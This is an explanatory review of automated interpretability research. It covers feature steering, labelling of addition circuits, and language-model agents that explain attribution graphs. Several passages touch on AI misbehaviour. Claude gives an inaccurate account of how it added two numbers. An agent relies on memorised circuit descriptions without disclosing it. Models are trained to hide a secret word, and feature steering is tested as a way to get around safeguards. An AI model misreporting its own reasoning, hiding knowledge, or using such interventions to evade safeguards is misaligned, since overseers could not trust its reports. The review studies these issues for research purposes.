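
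The comparison with the most influential features is also less clear than it looks in the table. For the automatic and human groups, Birardi and Paulo tried all seven combinations of concepts and counted a state as redirected if any of them worked. The most influential features had no labels, so they could only amplify them all together. Only 30.1 percent of the individual attempts with automatic groups succeeded, and 26.2 percent of those with human groups.

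In an earlier run, the researchers gave the influential features the automatic labels and tried the same seven combinations. The top 21 features redirected 63 percent of the states, the top 100 redirected 69 percent, and the top 200 redirected 82 percent, the same share as the automatic groups. The researchers rejected this run as unfair because it used the automatic labels, but it still helps explain the result in the table. About 90 percent of the top 21 features were also in the automatic groups, so the labels probably helped mainly by letting the researchers try several ways of leaving out the wrong features.

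### How much the search contributes

The headline success rates for the four subjects are 72.8 percent for states, 77.8 percent for books, 41.7 percent for products and 18.9 percent for paintings. These also come from a search for the best settings for each pair. The next table shows how the rates rise as the researchers allow themselves more choice:

| Subject | All three concepts, fixed strength | Best combination for the subject | Best combination for each pair | Best combination and strength for each pair |
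|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 31.4% | 43.6% | 69.8% | 72.8% |
| Books | 6.7% | 66.7% | 76.7% | 77.8% |
| Products | 23.5% | 34.1% | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| Paintings | 4.4% | 6.7% | 13.3% | 18.9% |

If a pair still failed after the seven combinations, the researchers tried seven strengths between 0.1 and 20, and then up to six more. This search corrects some real problems. For example, when they swapped Ohio to Oklahoma at a strength of 20, the output began with a fragment of computer code. The swap succeeded at a strength of 5, as did 37 of 42 Oklahoma pairs that they retested at that strength.

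However, the search stops when the desired answer appears, so the last column shows how often at least one setting works. Anyone using the groups to predict the effect of steering would have to choose a setting in advance. The second column of percentages is closer to that situation, and it implies success in about two-thirds of cases for books, less than half for states, a third for products and almost none for paintings.

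### Random and influence-matched controls

A search with so many attempts might find the right answer by luck, so Birardi and Paulo ran two controls. In the first, they replaced the groups with random features, matching the number of features in each layer. They made three random selections for each pair, searched over strengths and kept the best result. In the second, they added features, starting with the most influential, until the total influence matched that of the groups. They again searched over strengths, but not over combinations.

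| Subject | Groups | Random features | Influence-matched features |
|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Books | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Products | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Paintings | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

Some of these figures need correcting or qualifying. Another table in the paper gives a success rate of 4.6 percent for single random selections on US states. The best of three selections can't do worse than a single one, so either one of the two figures is wrong or they use different scoring rules. The influence-matched results for products appear to cover 90 pairs, not the 132 stated, and the groups succeeded on 50.0 percent of those. For paintings, the influence-matched control covered only 56 pairs. The groups succeeded on 16.1 percent of them, and the difference from 7.1 percent could easily be chance.

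The controls also had fewer attempts: three selections of random features, compared with seven combinations for the groups. With seven independent selections, the random rate for products would be at most about 17 percent, well below the groups' 41.7 percent. Luck therefore can't explain the results for states, books and products.

Neither control isolates the effect of the labels completely, because neither was matched to the groups in both number of features and influence. The random features come from outside all the groups, so they probably have less influence as well as less relevant content. The influence-matched sets contain fewer features than the groups, and the number can matter. For example, the researchers normally amplified 67 features to redirect questions about other companies to Facebook. Amplifying all 67 could make Gemma answer Mark Zuckerberg instead of the founder of Alibaba,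 but amplifying only the 1, 3, 5 or 10 most influential never worked at any strength.

### Removing an answer is easier than installing one

The random controls also show why the test requires a specific new answer. At the default settings, random features often removed the original answer without producing the desired one:

| Subject | Original answer removed by groups | Original answer removed by random features |
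|---|---|---|
| US states | 92.8% | 83.4% |
| Books | 64.4% | 88.1% |
| Products | 64.4% | 87.4% |
| Paintings | 37.8% | 74.4% |

For three of the four subjects, random features removed the original answer more often than the groups did. Strong steering disrupts the model, and almost any large disruption can stop it from outputting "Austin". Producing "Sacramento" requires features specific to California or its capital. The disappearance of an answer after researchers suppress a group is by itself weak evidence for the group's label, especially if they steer strongly and have no random control.

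### What the failures show about the labels

Some failures suggest that a label is wrong or too broad. Birardi and Paulo tried to redirect a question about Windows to Oculus, the virtual reality company, by steering the groups labelled as the company. This should have made "Palmer", the first name of the company's founder, more likely, but Gemma gave a probability of about 55 percent to "Rift", the name of an Oculus product. The groups seem to represent the product instead. In a swap from Vermont to Kansas, Gemma answered "Hutchinson", a city in Kansas but not its capital, so the features in the Kansas groups may represent cities in Kansas generally. Birardi and Paulo treat these explanations as hypotheses because they came up with them after seeing the outputs.

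A hit can also overstate success. When the researchers steered the groups for the painter and the painter's first name, only one swap counted as a hit, the one meant to change Georges Seurat to Claude Monet. "Claude" already ranked third among Gemma's possible answers before any steering. Even with steering, its probability reached only about 6 percent, and "Georges" remained more likely.

The researchers give three reasons for the poor results on paintings. First names such as "Claude" have many other associations, the group for a painter overlaps with the group for the painter's first name, and these graphs have the highest share of error nodes, at 17 percent. In the appendix, they call the evidence on paintings weak. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* nevertheless claims in its abstract that the groups respond to steering as predicted in all four domains.

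In all four subjects, as in Patel and colleagues' test on capitals, the intermediate step has a proper name, which the rules can take from a test prompt. The results don't show whether the rules would work when an intermediate step has no obvious name. They also come from a single 2-billion-parameter model and one set of transcoder features.

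## Why do labels that work for capital cities fall short on addition?

To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model can go through an intermediate step that is easy to label, Texas, but the steps in a sum mostly have no names. Researchers who traced addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku by hand found features for conditions such as "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9", which short automatic labels tend to reduce to "digits" or "numbers". Better labels would solve only part of the problem, because an attribution graph records how a model computed one particular sum, and transcoders may split a general rule into many special cases.

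### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

When Lindsey and colleagues traced the prompt "calc: 36+59=" in 2025, they found two sets of features working in parallel. One estimated the size of the answer and the other fixed its last digit:

| Features for | Rough size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| One of the numbers | add something near 57 | add something ending in 9 |
| The pair | something near 36 plus something near 60 | something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9 |
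| The sum | near 92 | ends in 5 |

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the rough estimate can be wrong by up to four and still lead to 95, and neither path has to carry a 1. But when the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described the method taught in school, including the carried 1. The graph for its answer in that conversation contained the same sets of features as before.

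To see what each feature responds to, the researchers ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted the feature's activity on a square, with one number on each axis. A feature that depends on the total produces a diagonal band, while one that depends on the last digits produces a regular grid of dots. The feature for last digits 6 and 9 covers 200 of the 10,000 sums, counting both orders. The label "numbers" fits all 10,000 sums and every feature in the table above, so a language model that grouped features by such labels would have no basis for separating the two paths.

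Passages from ordinary text can make the label worse. The same feature was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of about 39 minutes began at minute 6 and so ended at minute 45. It was also active in academic citations, including one to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose volume numbers count up from 1959, so the volume was published in 1959 + 36 = 1995. An explainer that saw several such passages might well write "citation years". Lindsey and colleagues showed that the feature was doing addition there too. When they replaced it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected because 9 + 9 ends in 8.

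An addition feature's effect also depends on the rest of the problem. In "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4 + 5 promoted the answer "9", but they also fed later features that used 9 as a step towards 27. The label "say 9" would describe only the first effect.

### Groups called "digit tokens"

Patel and colleagues tried their method, in which GPT-5 mini groups features by reading their labels, on about 200 sums of two- and three-digit numbers in Gemma-2-2B. In the two graphs they show, for 114 + 405 and 60 + 90, the groups have names such as "digit tokens", "plus sign", "year digits" and "digits and currency". No group represents the size of the answer, a carried digit or a lookup. A language model then sorted the group names from all the graphs:

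| What the name describes | Groups | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A token in the prompt | 1,228 | 65% |
| A number to output | 542 | 29% |
| A step in the arithmetic | 12 | 1% |
| Something else | 103 | 5% |

On the capitals questions, by contrast, almost every graph had a group for the intermediate step.

In a sample of 20 graphs, the addition groups still scored 87 percent on feature detection and 70 percent on text detection, where guessing would score 10 and 50 percent. The features in a group of digit features do belong together, so a judge can recognise them without knowing what they contribute to the sum. Patel and colleagues conclude that the scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals anything about the computation.

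The instructions probably contribute to the vague labels. GPT-5 mini relies mainly on passages of ordinary text, where many digits belong to years and prices. It must also write labels of at most five everyday words and include any proper name that recurs in the passages. These rules work well for a Texas feature, but "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9" contains no proper name and is too long.

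The comparison may be part of the problem. The two-path account describes Claude, and Patel and colleagues don't report checking by hand that Gemma's graphs contain the same features. Gemma also writes its answers one digit at a time, so the graph for 114 + 405 explains only the "5" at the start of 519. A path for the last digit might matter little at that point. The missing groups for size are harder to explain this way, since the first digit depends on how big the answer is.

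### Groups called "sums near 42"

ADAG produced more specific labels. Arora and colleagues traced all 10,000 sums in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which took about six hours on four graphics processors. They divided the neurons into 256 groups by their causes and effects. The circuit for 18 + 24 contains 57 of these groups, with labels such as "sums near 42", "correct even sums" and "first operand 13". The explainers received only addition problems and the numbers that each group promoted or suppressed, so they were less likely to write about years or currency.

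These labels are still incomplete. A plot of the "sums near 42" group's influence across the 10,000 sums shows that it is active when the total is near 40 or near 140, so it may respond to the last two digits of the total, which is a different rule from the one in the label. Other labels are too general to tell groups apart. Four of the 57 groups are called "not[correct sums]" and two are called "correct diverse addition".

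Arora and colleagues also removed each group, or doubled its activity, and recorded the probability of each answer. The main competitor to 42 was 18, a repeat of the first number. For most groups, removal left the probability of 42 between 90 and 94 percent. Four of the more informative results are:

| Group | 42, group removed | 18, group removed | 42, group doubled | 18, group doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
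| correct even operand sums | 81.2% | 14.1% | 93.0% | 6.7% |
| sums near 42 | 93.8% | 5.3% | 89.1% | 10.6% |
| first operand echo | 75.4% | 24.4% | 99.6% | 0.3% |
| not[sums near 20] | 98.8% | 1.0% | 77.3% | 22.2% |

The first result partly fits its label. Removing the group also raised the odd answers 41 and 43 to 2.8 and 1.5 percent, as expected if the group helps to keep the answer even. Doubling "sums near 42" made 42 slightly less likely, which the label does not predict. The last two labels appear to be reversed on this problem. A group that echoes the first operand should promote 18, but removing it made 18 much more likely. A group that suppresses sums near 20 should make 18 less likely, but doubling it made 18 more likely. A reader relying on the labels would have predicted the last three results wrongly, perhaps because the labels describe behaviour over the whole set of sums and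 a group may act differently on 18 + 24.

Removing or doubling any one of the 57 groups did not change the model's top answer, although removing a single group had been enough to change it on the Dallas question. Arora and colleagues point to earlier research that found this model adds with a "bag of heuristics", many partial rules that each shift the answer slightly. If so, testing one group at a time will rarely reveal much, and researchers would need to remove several related groups together. The appendix gives no description scores for the addition groups, so they can't be compared with the scores for capitals.

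### One sum and the general rule

In their joint review, Lindsey and colleagues call attribution graphs "execution traces" and point out that a graph of one sum can't directly show how the model computes *x* + *y* in general. The last digits can form 55 pairs if order doesn't matter, and the graph for 36 + 59 contains the feature for one of them. Perfect labels for every node in that graph would not show whether the model handles the other 54 pairs in the same way.

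The features themselves may also be misleading. Other researchers, whose work the joint review cites, found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. A helix combines a line, along which numbers get larger, with a circle, around which they repeat. Here is a simplified version of the circular part, with one full turn for every ten numbers. Each step of 1 is then a turn of 36 degrees:

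- 36 is at the same angle as 6, which is 6 × 36° = 216°.
- 59 is at the same angle as 9, which is 9 × 36° = 324°.
- The angles add up to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°.
- 180° is the angle for 5, so the sum ends in 5.

This one rule gives the last digit of any sum without a table of pairs, but attribution graphs of the same task show features that look like table entries. The joint review suggests that transcoders "shatter" the geometry. Their training rewards preserving information with few active features, but doesn't reward preserving the shape in which the model stores it. A transcoder can therefore give the right output on every prompt by covering a smooth curve with many small patches, one of which is the feature for 6 and 9.

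Neither the experiment with the *Polymer* citation nor ADAG's results show which account is correct. In the experiment, switching to the feature for 9 and 9 changed the last digit from 5 to 8, but this could be because the model looks up a different entry or because the feature's output rotates the circle further. ADAG groups the original model's own neurons, so no transcoder has broken anything up, and the groups still look like separate rules. However, the researchers chose to make 256 groups. Labels such as "sums near 83", "sums near 88" and "sums near 90", all from the circuit for 18 + 24, could describe neighbouring pieces of one continuous scale.

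A similar problem came up in a simpler task. For *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire trained cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 Small and tested them on a circuit that researchers had already worked out by other means. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model has to continue with a number greater than 11. As Lindsey and colleagues report in the joint review, one feature was active only for years ending in a number close to 11, where it promoted larger numbers and suppressed smaller ones. Others promoted large numbers whatever the starting year. One feature promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with this task. The resulting account of the circuit differed from the earlier one, mainly because some features responded to only a narrow range of years. Goodfire attributed this narrowness to the way sparse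 transcoders learn, and suggested that graphs for many years might give a more general view.

### Looking at many prompts together

ADAG's clustering is the most developed attempt to go beyond a single prompt. Each group has a role across the whole dataset, and a plot over the 10,000 sums can show a regularity that no single graph contains. But the connections between groups still come from one sum at a time. The diagram for 18 + 24 shows which groups influenced one another on that problem, and a person has to work out which connections would recur on other sums.

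Merging the graphs themselves might supply those general connections, but the joint review mentions this only as possible future work. Averaging the graphs would work badly for addition. The feature for 6 and 9 is relevant to 2 percent of the sums, so its connections would almost disappear from the average, while features for the plus sign would dominate. A useful method would first have to identify features that play the same role, such as those for 6 and 9 and for 7 and 9, which vague labels don't show. The review also suggests training new kinds of replacement model that keep related inputs together in one structure.

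Another approach ignores labels and counts recurring patterns of connections, called network motifs. Biologists developed it to study networks such as those in which genes regulate one another. They count each small pattern in the real network and in many randomised versions with the same number of connections per node, then calculate

z = (real count − average random count) / standard deviation of the random counts

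An informal analysis of 99 public attribution graphs, which has not been peer reviewed, found an excess of feedforward loops in every graph, with an average z-score of about 26. In a feedforward loop, one node influences another both directly and through a third. The Dallas graph contains many of them. But the overall profile of connection patterns was very similar across arithmetic, factual recall, code and other tasks. Some patterns were stronger in certain tasks, though the samples were small and the task categories broad.

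A feedforward loop also isn't necessarily a separate step in the computation. Suppose three features in successive layers all represent Texas, and each one activates those after it. They form a feedforward loop, but a person would group all three into one supernode, and the loop would no longer appear in the diagram.

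## Can a language model write the account of a circuit, or answer questions about it?

Even when every group in a graph has a good label, someone has to explain how the groups fit together. Language models can write that account, and agents (language models that call tools and act on the results) can explore a graph to answer questions about it. The accounts read well, but researchers have mostly tested easier things than whether they are true, such as whether the prose matches the labels or whether the agent answers a question correctly.

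### What an account claims beyond its labels

An account of a circuit makes several claims that each need their own evidence: the order of the steps, the relative importance of the routes, what ran in parallel and, often by implication, what would have happened otherwise.

Take an invented graph for the Dallas question with three groups, "Dallas", "Texas" and "say Austin". All the edges are positive, and the groups receive their input in these shares:

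| Group | Input from "Dallas" | Input from "Texas" | Input from error nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 80% | – | 20% |
| say Austin | 20% | 50% | 30% |

The route from Dallas through Texas carries 40 percent (0.8 × 0.5) of the influence on "say Austin", and the direct route from Dallas carries 20 percent. The other 40 percent comes from error nodes, 30 percent directly and 10 percent (0.2 × 0.5) through Texas.

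A cautious account of this graph might be:

> Dallas features activate Texas features, which promote "Austin". A parallel, direct route from Dallas has about half as much influence. Two-fifths of the influence comes from error nodes.

A more fluent one might be:

> The model first identifies Texas as the state Dallas is in. It then retrieves the state's capital and outputs Austin with high confidence. It could not have found the answer without identifying Texas.

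| Claim | Account | Evidence it needs | Does the graph provide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas activates Texas | Both | A positive edge from Dallas to Texas | Yes |
| The direct route has half as much influence | Cautious | The edge weights along both routes | Yes, but error nodes could hide a larger route |
| Two-fifths comes from error nodes | Cautious | The error nodes' shares | Yes |
| The model looks up the capital | Fluent | A group for "capital" that feeds "say Austin" | No, there is no such group |
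| The model is confident | Fluent | The probability of "Austin" | No, the edges don't show it |
| Without Texas, the model would fail | Fluent | An experiment that removes the Texas group | No, and the direct route might be enough |

The last claim sounds like a harmless summary, but it would be false if the direct route could produce "Austin" by itself.

In their joint review, Lindsey and colleagues treat graphs as hypotheses to test with interventions. An account based on a graph alone is therefore also a hypothesis, even if it is cautious and claims nothing beyond the graph.

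### An account that checks its own claims

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) describes ELIA, a web application for non-specialists that writes such accounts automatically. ELIA analyses OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. It gives a picture of each graph and a text summary of the graph's most active features to a version of Alibaba's Qwen model that can read images. Qwen then writes a few paragraphs on how information moves from OLMo-2's early layers to its late ones.

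ELIA also checks its explanations. The explainer extracts the factual claims from its own text, and a program compares the numbers and feature names in them with the stored data. The explainer itself judges whether the remaining claims are plausible. Across the three kinds of circuit explanation, 297 of 308 claims (96 percent) passed.

A pass can mean little, as the published example for the prompt "The capital of France is" shows. The account calls the late layers a "decision-making hub" and says their high activity indicates strong confidence. The judge approved both claims because they fit a general principle that late layers combine information to produce the output, but that principle would support the same claims about any prompt.

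The judge also approved a claim that the middle layers move from recognising basic terms to a more nuanced understanding. But features in layers 8, 19 and 20 all have the label "country-related phrases", so the labels show no such progression. In another case, the account suggests that a "country names" feature in layer 31 is probably crucial to producing "Paris". The check confirmed that layer 31 has a feature with that label, but this is not evidence that the feature matters for the answer.

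Eidt and Feldhus try to keep the explainer from approving its own work by giving it fixed rules and settings that make its answers repeatable. Repeatable answers can still be wrong, and checking an account against a feature's label won't reveal an error in the label. The labels may be crude, since ELIA's transcoder has only 512 features per layer, compared with about 16,000 in the Gemma transcoders.

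In a causal test, removing the features and paths that ELIA had picked out changed the output probability much more than removing random ones. This supports the choice of components, but it doesn't show that the account describes their roles correctly.

In a user study of ELIA, 18 computer science students answered three multiple-choice questions about each type of analysis. Even novices got 95 percent right. The students evidently understood ELIA's explanations, but their scores don't measure whether those explanations were true.

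### When "because" needs an experiment

Mahale (2026), in *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations*, had a language model explain a circuit of attention heads in one or two sentences. The circuit, one of the best known in GPT-2 Small, performs a task called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 Small predicts "Mary". One generated explanation attributes this prediction to a head that gives "Mary" 66.5 percent of its attention and "John" 7 percent.

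These explanations scored 99 percent for quality, compared with 60 percent for explanations from a fixed template. But an explanation's score is just the share of five items it mentions: specific heads, attention percentages, the predicted word, and the names of both people. An explanation that named the wrong heads could still get full marks. The template had no place for percentages or the second person's name, so it could not score above 60 percent.

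Mahale's removal experiment gives little support to the causal claim implied by the word "because". Removing the six heads Mahale had identified as most important reduced GPT-2's preference for "Mary" over "John" by 22 percent on average, while removing six random heads reduced it by 28.8 percent. Mahale attributes the small drop to backup heads that compensate for the removed ones. If so, an accurate account would have to mention the backup heads, because the model can do most of the task without the heads in the explanation.

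### Agents that run their own experiments

Unlike these writers, an agent can test a claim before including it. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) presents one called HyVE. For each component in a circuit, HyVE examines the component's activity, proposes a role, and writes code for an experiment on the model. If the result contradicts the proposal, it tries again, up to three times. It then writes a short description of how information flows between the components and infers what task the circuit performs.

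The researchers tested HyVE on 84 small transformers whose components have known roles, because each transformer was trained to follow the structure of a short program. One computes the share of tokens so far that are "x", so "c, x, a" gives 0, 1/2, 1/3. An MLP layer marks each "x", and an attention head in the next layer averages the marks. They also tried HyVE on a circuit of ten components that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. The table shows the results with four different language models running the agent:

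| Model running HyVE | Correct type of role | Role description score (0 to 1) | Correct task description | Code that ran | Correct roles in Llama's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% | not tested |

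The components have five types of role, but 72 of the 163 share one type, so always choosing that type would be right 44 percent of the time. The written role descriptions are a harder test, and even the best models scored below 0.6 on them.

Gemini identified the task much more reliably than it described the components, so an agent can identify what a circuit does without correctly describing how. Khan and colleagues scored the task description but not the account of information flow, so their scores don't show whether that account is correct. These circuits would be good for scoring such accounts because the right answer is known, although they average only about two components.

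The agent also gets examples of each circuit's inputs and outputs, which may be enough to identify the task. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, without HyVE's fixed procedure. Claude Code identified the task as often as HyVE did with the same underlying model, but it ran a causal experiment on only 15 of the circuits. It relied on observation alone for 12 and never loaded the transformer for the other four.

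Without HyVE's experiments, the share of correct task descriptions fell from 83 to 69 percent with Gemini and from 75 to 65 percent with Claude. But an experiment can leave part of a claim untested. In one case, an agent proposed that an MLP layer detects spam by combining information from earlier words. It planned to alter the layer's activity and check whether performance dropped. A drop would show that the layer matters, but it would be just as likely if the layer processed each word separately, which is what it actually does.

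Gemini gave the best task descriptions on the small circuits, but in its fluent account of the Llama circuit it got seven of the ten components wrong and two only partly right. This was often because it mistook activity that accompanied the answer for a cause of it. One circuit is too few to rank the models, but it shows that good results on artificial circuits may not carry over to ordinary language models.

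### When the agent may already know the story

Unlike an artificial circuit, a published circuit may be one the agent has read about. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits and compared its explanations with the original researchers'. The agent did reasonably well, but no better than the same model did in a single pass over a fixed set of experimental results.

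When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the indirect-object circuit without giving it any data, it listed specific heads and their functions from memory. During the analysis, it never mentioned that it recognised the task. To test whether it used the evidence, they mixed the experimental results with shuffled ones. Its explanations became much less accurate only when more than about 70 percent of the data was shuffled. Claude therefore used the data to some extent, but its steady performance at lower noise levels could reflect memory or an ability to detect the pattern despite the noise.

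The published explanations aren't always reliable either. Earlier researchers described one head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but on 150 ordinary texts, it attended most to that token only 42 percent of the time. An agent that repeated the published description would have scored well even though the description is doubtful.

The same problem affects accounts of the Dallas graph, because a language model could write the standard two-step explanation from general knowledge without looking at any of the graph's edges.

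### Asking questions of a graph

In *Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues, 2026), a person asks a question about a model in plain language, and a group of agents looks for the answer in an attribution graph. The person might ask whether a prediction depends on spurious features, which tend to accompany the right answer but are not a sound reason for it. The agents move through the graph over several steps by calling tools. For each type of task, they receive a "skill", which combines written instructions with suitable tools, such as one for steering transcoder features. The agents need no additional training.

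The researchers presented the system at two ICML 2026 workshops, with three tests related to AI safety:

- In one, the agents look for spurious features in the circuits of probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity.
- In another, they look for knowledge hidden in models fine-tuned on a version of the game Taboo, in which the model has a secret word that it must not say.
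- The third tests whether interventions on features can get around a model's safeguards.

According to the abstract, the system does at least as well on all three tests as specialised methods that don't use the graph. The abstract gives no scores and doesn't name those methods or the models studied, so the size of any advantage is unclear.

The secret word is partly a good test because the agents can't know it from published research, but finding it may not require understanding a circuit. If a feature labelled "moon" is active while the model gives hints about the moon, an agent could find the word from a list of labels alone. The question about spurious features is closer to a test of whether an agent can explain the circuit, since the answer depends on whether a feature influences the prediction as well as whether it is active. But an agent could still answer correctly because a label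 looks suspicious, then describe a route that the model doesn't use.

A correct answer is therefore evidence that the agents found something useful, but it is unclear how much the graph helped. The specialised methods may differ from Circuit Oracle in other ways, such as the language model they use or the number of attempts they make. A more informative comparison would give the same agents the same labels and tools but shuffle the graph's edges. If the agents did equally well, the original edges would have contributed nothing.

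An agent that moves through a graph step by step can also miss parts of it. In the invented Dallas graph, an agent that started at "say Austin" and always followed the largest edge backwards would reach Texas and then Dallas. Every step in its account would be correct, but it would miss the direct route. The abstract doesn't explain how Circuit Oracle's agents choose which edges to follow.

Nobody appears to have published a basic test of how accurately language models read raw attribution graphs. Such a test could have a model identify which group gives "say Austin" its largest input, or work out the combined influence of two routes. A program could compute the right answers, so no judge would be needed. The test would also separate mistakes in reading the graph from mistakes in the graph itself.

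### Searching for graphs worth explaining

Patel and colleagues gave a language model a more modest task, choosing which graphs a person should read. After their method annotated 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia sentences, GPT-5.4 rated how interesting each graph was. The researchers reviewed ten of the highest-rated graphs by hand and found two worth presenting. They don't report how many interesting graphs the ratings missed.

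In one of the two, Gemma continues "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". The graph has several groups related to rivers, although the text doesn't mention water. Gemma went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River", and Patel and colleagues suggest that the river features reflect planning ahead.

That claim is about order and purpose, but the graph fits a simpler account equally well. "North Fork" is a common name for a branch of a river, so the river features may just help Gemma choose "Fork", with no plan for the words after it. One test would be to suppress the river features after Gemma has written "Fork" and see whether it still names a river. If it did, the case for planning would be weaker, though other features could also represent the plan.

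## How can an explanation of a whole circuit be scored, and do label errors add up?

Suppressing the river features would test the claim about planning directly on the model. Most published scores measure something narrower, such as how well a graph reproduces the model's output or how well labels fit the features, and a false explanation can score well on both. Label errors can build up along a chain of steps or cancel out within a group, depending mainly on whether the explainer keeps making the same mistake. Stricter tests compare an explanation's predictions with experimental results, but researchers have rarely applied them to explanations written by language models.

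### Three questions that scores blur

| Question | Typical scores | Why a high score isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Does the graph match the model? | Completeness, replacement, faithfulness | The right nodes can have the wrong labels |
| Do the labels match the nodes? | Detection, fuzzing, clarity | The nodes may have little to do with the behaviour |
| Does the account predict what the model does? | Accuracy at predicting new experiments | A judge may know the results without the account |

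Faithfulness is how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when researchers disable everything else. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that find circuits, calls it "a fuzzy and unbound metric". For a firmer measure, the researchers trained a small six-layer transformer to contain a known circuit. They could then count how many of the edges a method found belong to the circuit, and how many of the circuit's edges it missed. These counts don't depend on how the components are labelled.

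Labels can score well without explaining how a circuit works. Judges could recognise the groups of digit features in Gemma's addition graphs, but the groups revealed almost nothing about how Gemma adds. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* points out that a low score can result from a poor explanation or from a feature that is hard to interpret.

### How label errors combine

The following calculations are illustrative. Suppose an account depends on five labels, each with a 90 percent chance of being correct. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five are correct is

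0.9⁵ = 0.59

With ten labels it falls to 35 percent.

Grouping can reduce errors. Suppose a group has five features whose labels are each 80 percent reliable, and the group gets the right name whenever at least three labels are correct. The chance of a right name is then

0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.94

An account with five such groups would have all its names right 74 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for an account with five single features of the same reliability.

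Neither calculation holds if one explainer repeats the same mistake. In the extreme case, the five labels are always right or wrong together:

| | Independent errors | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| All five 90 percent labels are correct | 59% | 90% |
| Most of the five 80 percent labels are correct | 94% | 80% |

Shared errors make a flawless chain more likely, but they remove the benefit of taking a majority vote. Partly shared errors are more realistic. Suppose the explainer mislabels every feature in 10 percent of groups and makes independent errors in the rest, so that each label is still 80 percent reliable overall. The majority is then right 89 percent of the time, and adding features cannot raise that above 90 percent.

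The majority calculation also assumes that the features weren't grouped by their labels. When GPT-5 mini groups them that way, agreement within a group is not evidence that the labels are correct. A wrong label is more likely to stand out when features are grouped by their measured effects, as in ADAG.

An invented example shows how an error can survive every stage. A late feature is active in passages about Austin, where it makes the token "Austin" *less* likely because the text has just used the word. The explainer sees only the passages:

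| Stage | Text | Usual check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature label | "Austin (city)" | A judge predicts where the feature is active | Pass |
| Group name | "Austin" | A judge matches the feature's label to the group | Pass |
| Account | "Austin features then promote the answer" | A program compares the account with the group names | Pass |

The label correctly describes when the feature is active. The mistake is to infer from "active on Austin" that the feature "promotes Austin", and none of the checks measures whether it does. Suppressing the feature would expose the error, as steering exposed ADAG's misleading safety labels.

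An agent that runs experiments can also pass on errors. If Khan and colleagues' agent, HyVE, fails to confirm a component's role, it keeps its latest proposal as a tentative explanation and goes on to summarise the circuit. Khan and colleagues recommend keeping failed and incomplete experiments visible to the people who review the result.

### High label scores for untrained models

A model with random weights has learned nothing about language, so a score meant to detect learned features should be low for it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions. One was the model before training. For the other two, they replaced the trained weights with random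 numbers of the same mean and variance, but kept the trained token embeddings in one of them.

They also needed a control that should fail, so they used the trained model but gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred. This left no word with a consistent representation.

Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 features from each autoencoder and used the labels in a fuzzing test. The trained and random models scored similarly in many settings, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random models was wider in the smallest models. Heap and colleagues present the scores as curves, but Paper Notes, a website that summarises papers, gives areas under the curve for the largest model of 0.79 when trained, 0.87 to 0.88 with random weights and 0.50 for the control. If these second-hand figures are correct, the random models scored higher than the trained one.

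The likely reason is that many features of a random model respond to a single token, and such features are easy to label. A random network still gives each token a consistent representation, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "papers" or "small". To measure this, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each feature's activity over tokens:

H = −Σ *p* log *p*

Here *p* is the share of the feature's total activity that falls on one token. With base-2 logarithms, a feature active only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models but stayed low in random models, a difference that the average label score didn't show. Some features in the trained models had both high entropy and good labels.

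Some labels from the random models also overstate what their features respond to. One feature was active on the token "Christian", including in the name Hans Christian Andersen. Its label mentions nouns with strong connotations "often related to religion or technology". In an explanation of a circuit, that label could become a step about religion.

Several replies in an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, accept the result but dispute its implications. One commenter attributes the similar scores to single-token features. Another expects features from random models to look much worse on close inspection. The discussion also quotes a 2023 experiment by Anthropic on a one-layer model with random weights. Anthropic's researchers found many single-token features but could not make sense of the others, and concluded that training produces richer structure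 than the tokens alone. Heap and colleagues agree that features of trained models are more complex, and claim only that high average scores don't prove that an autoencoder has found learned computation.

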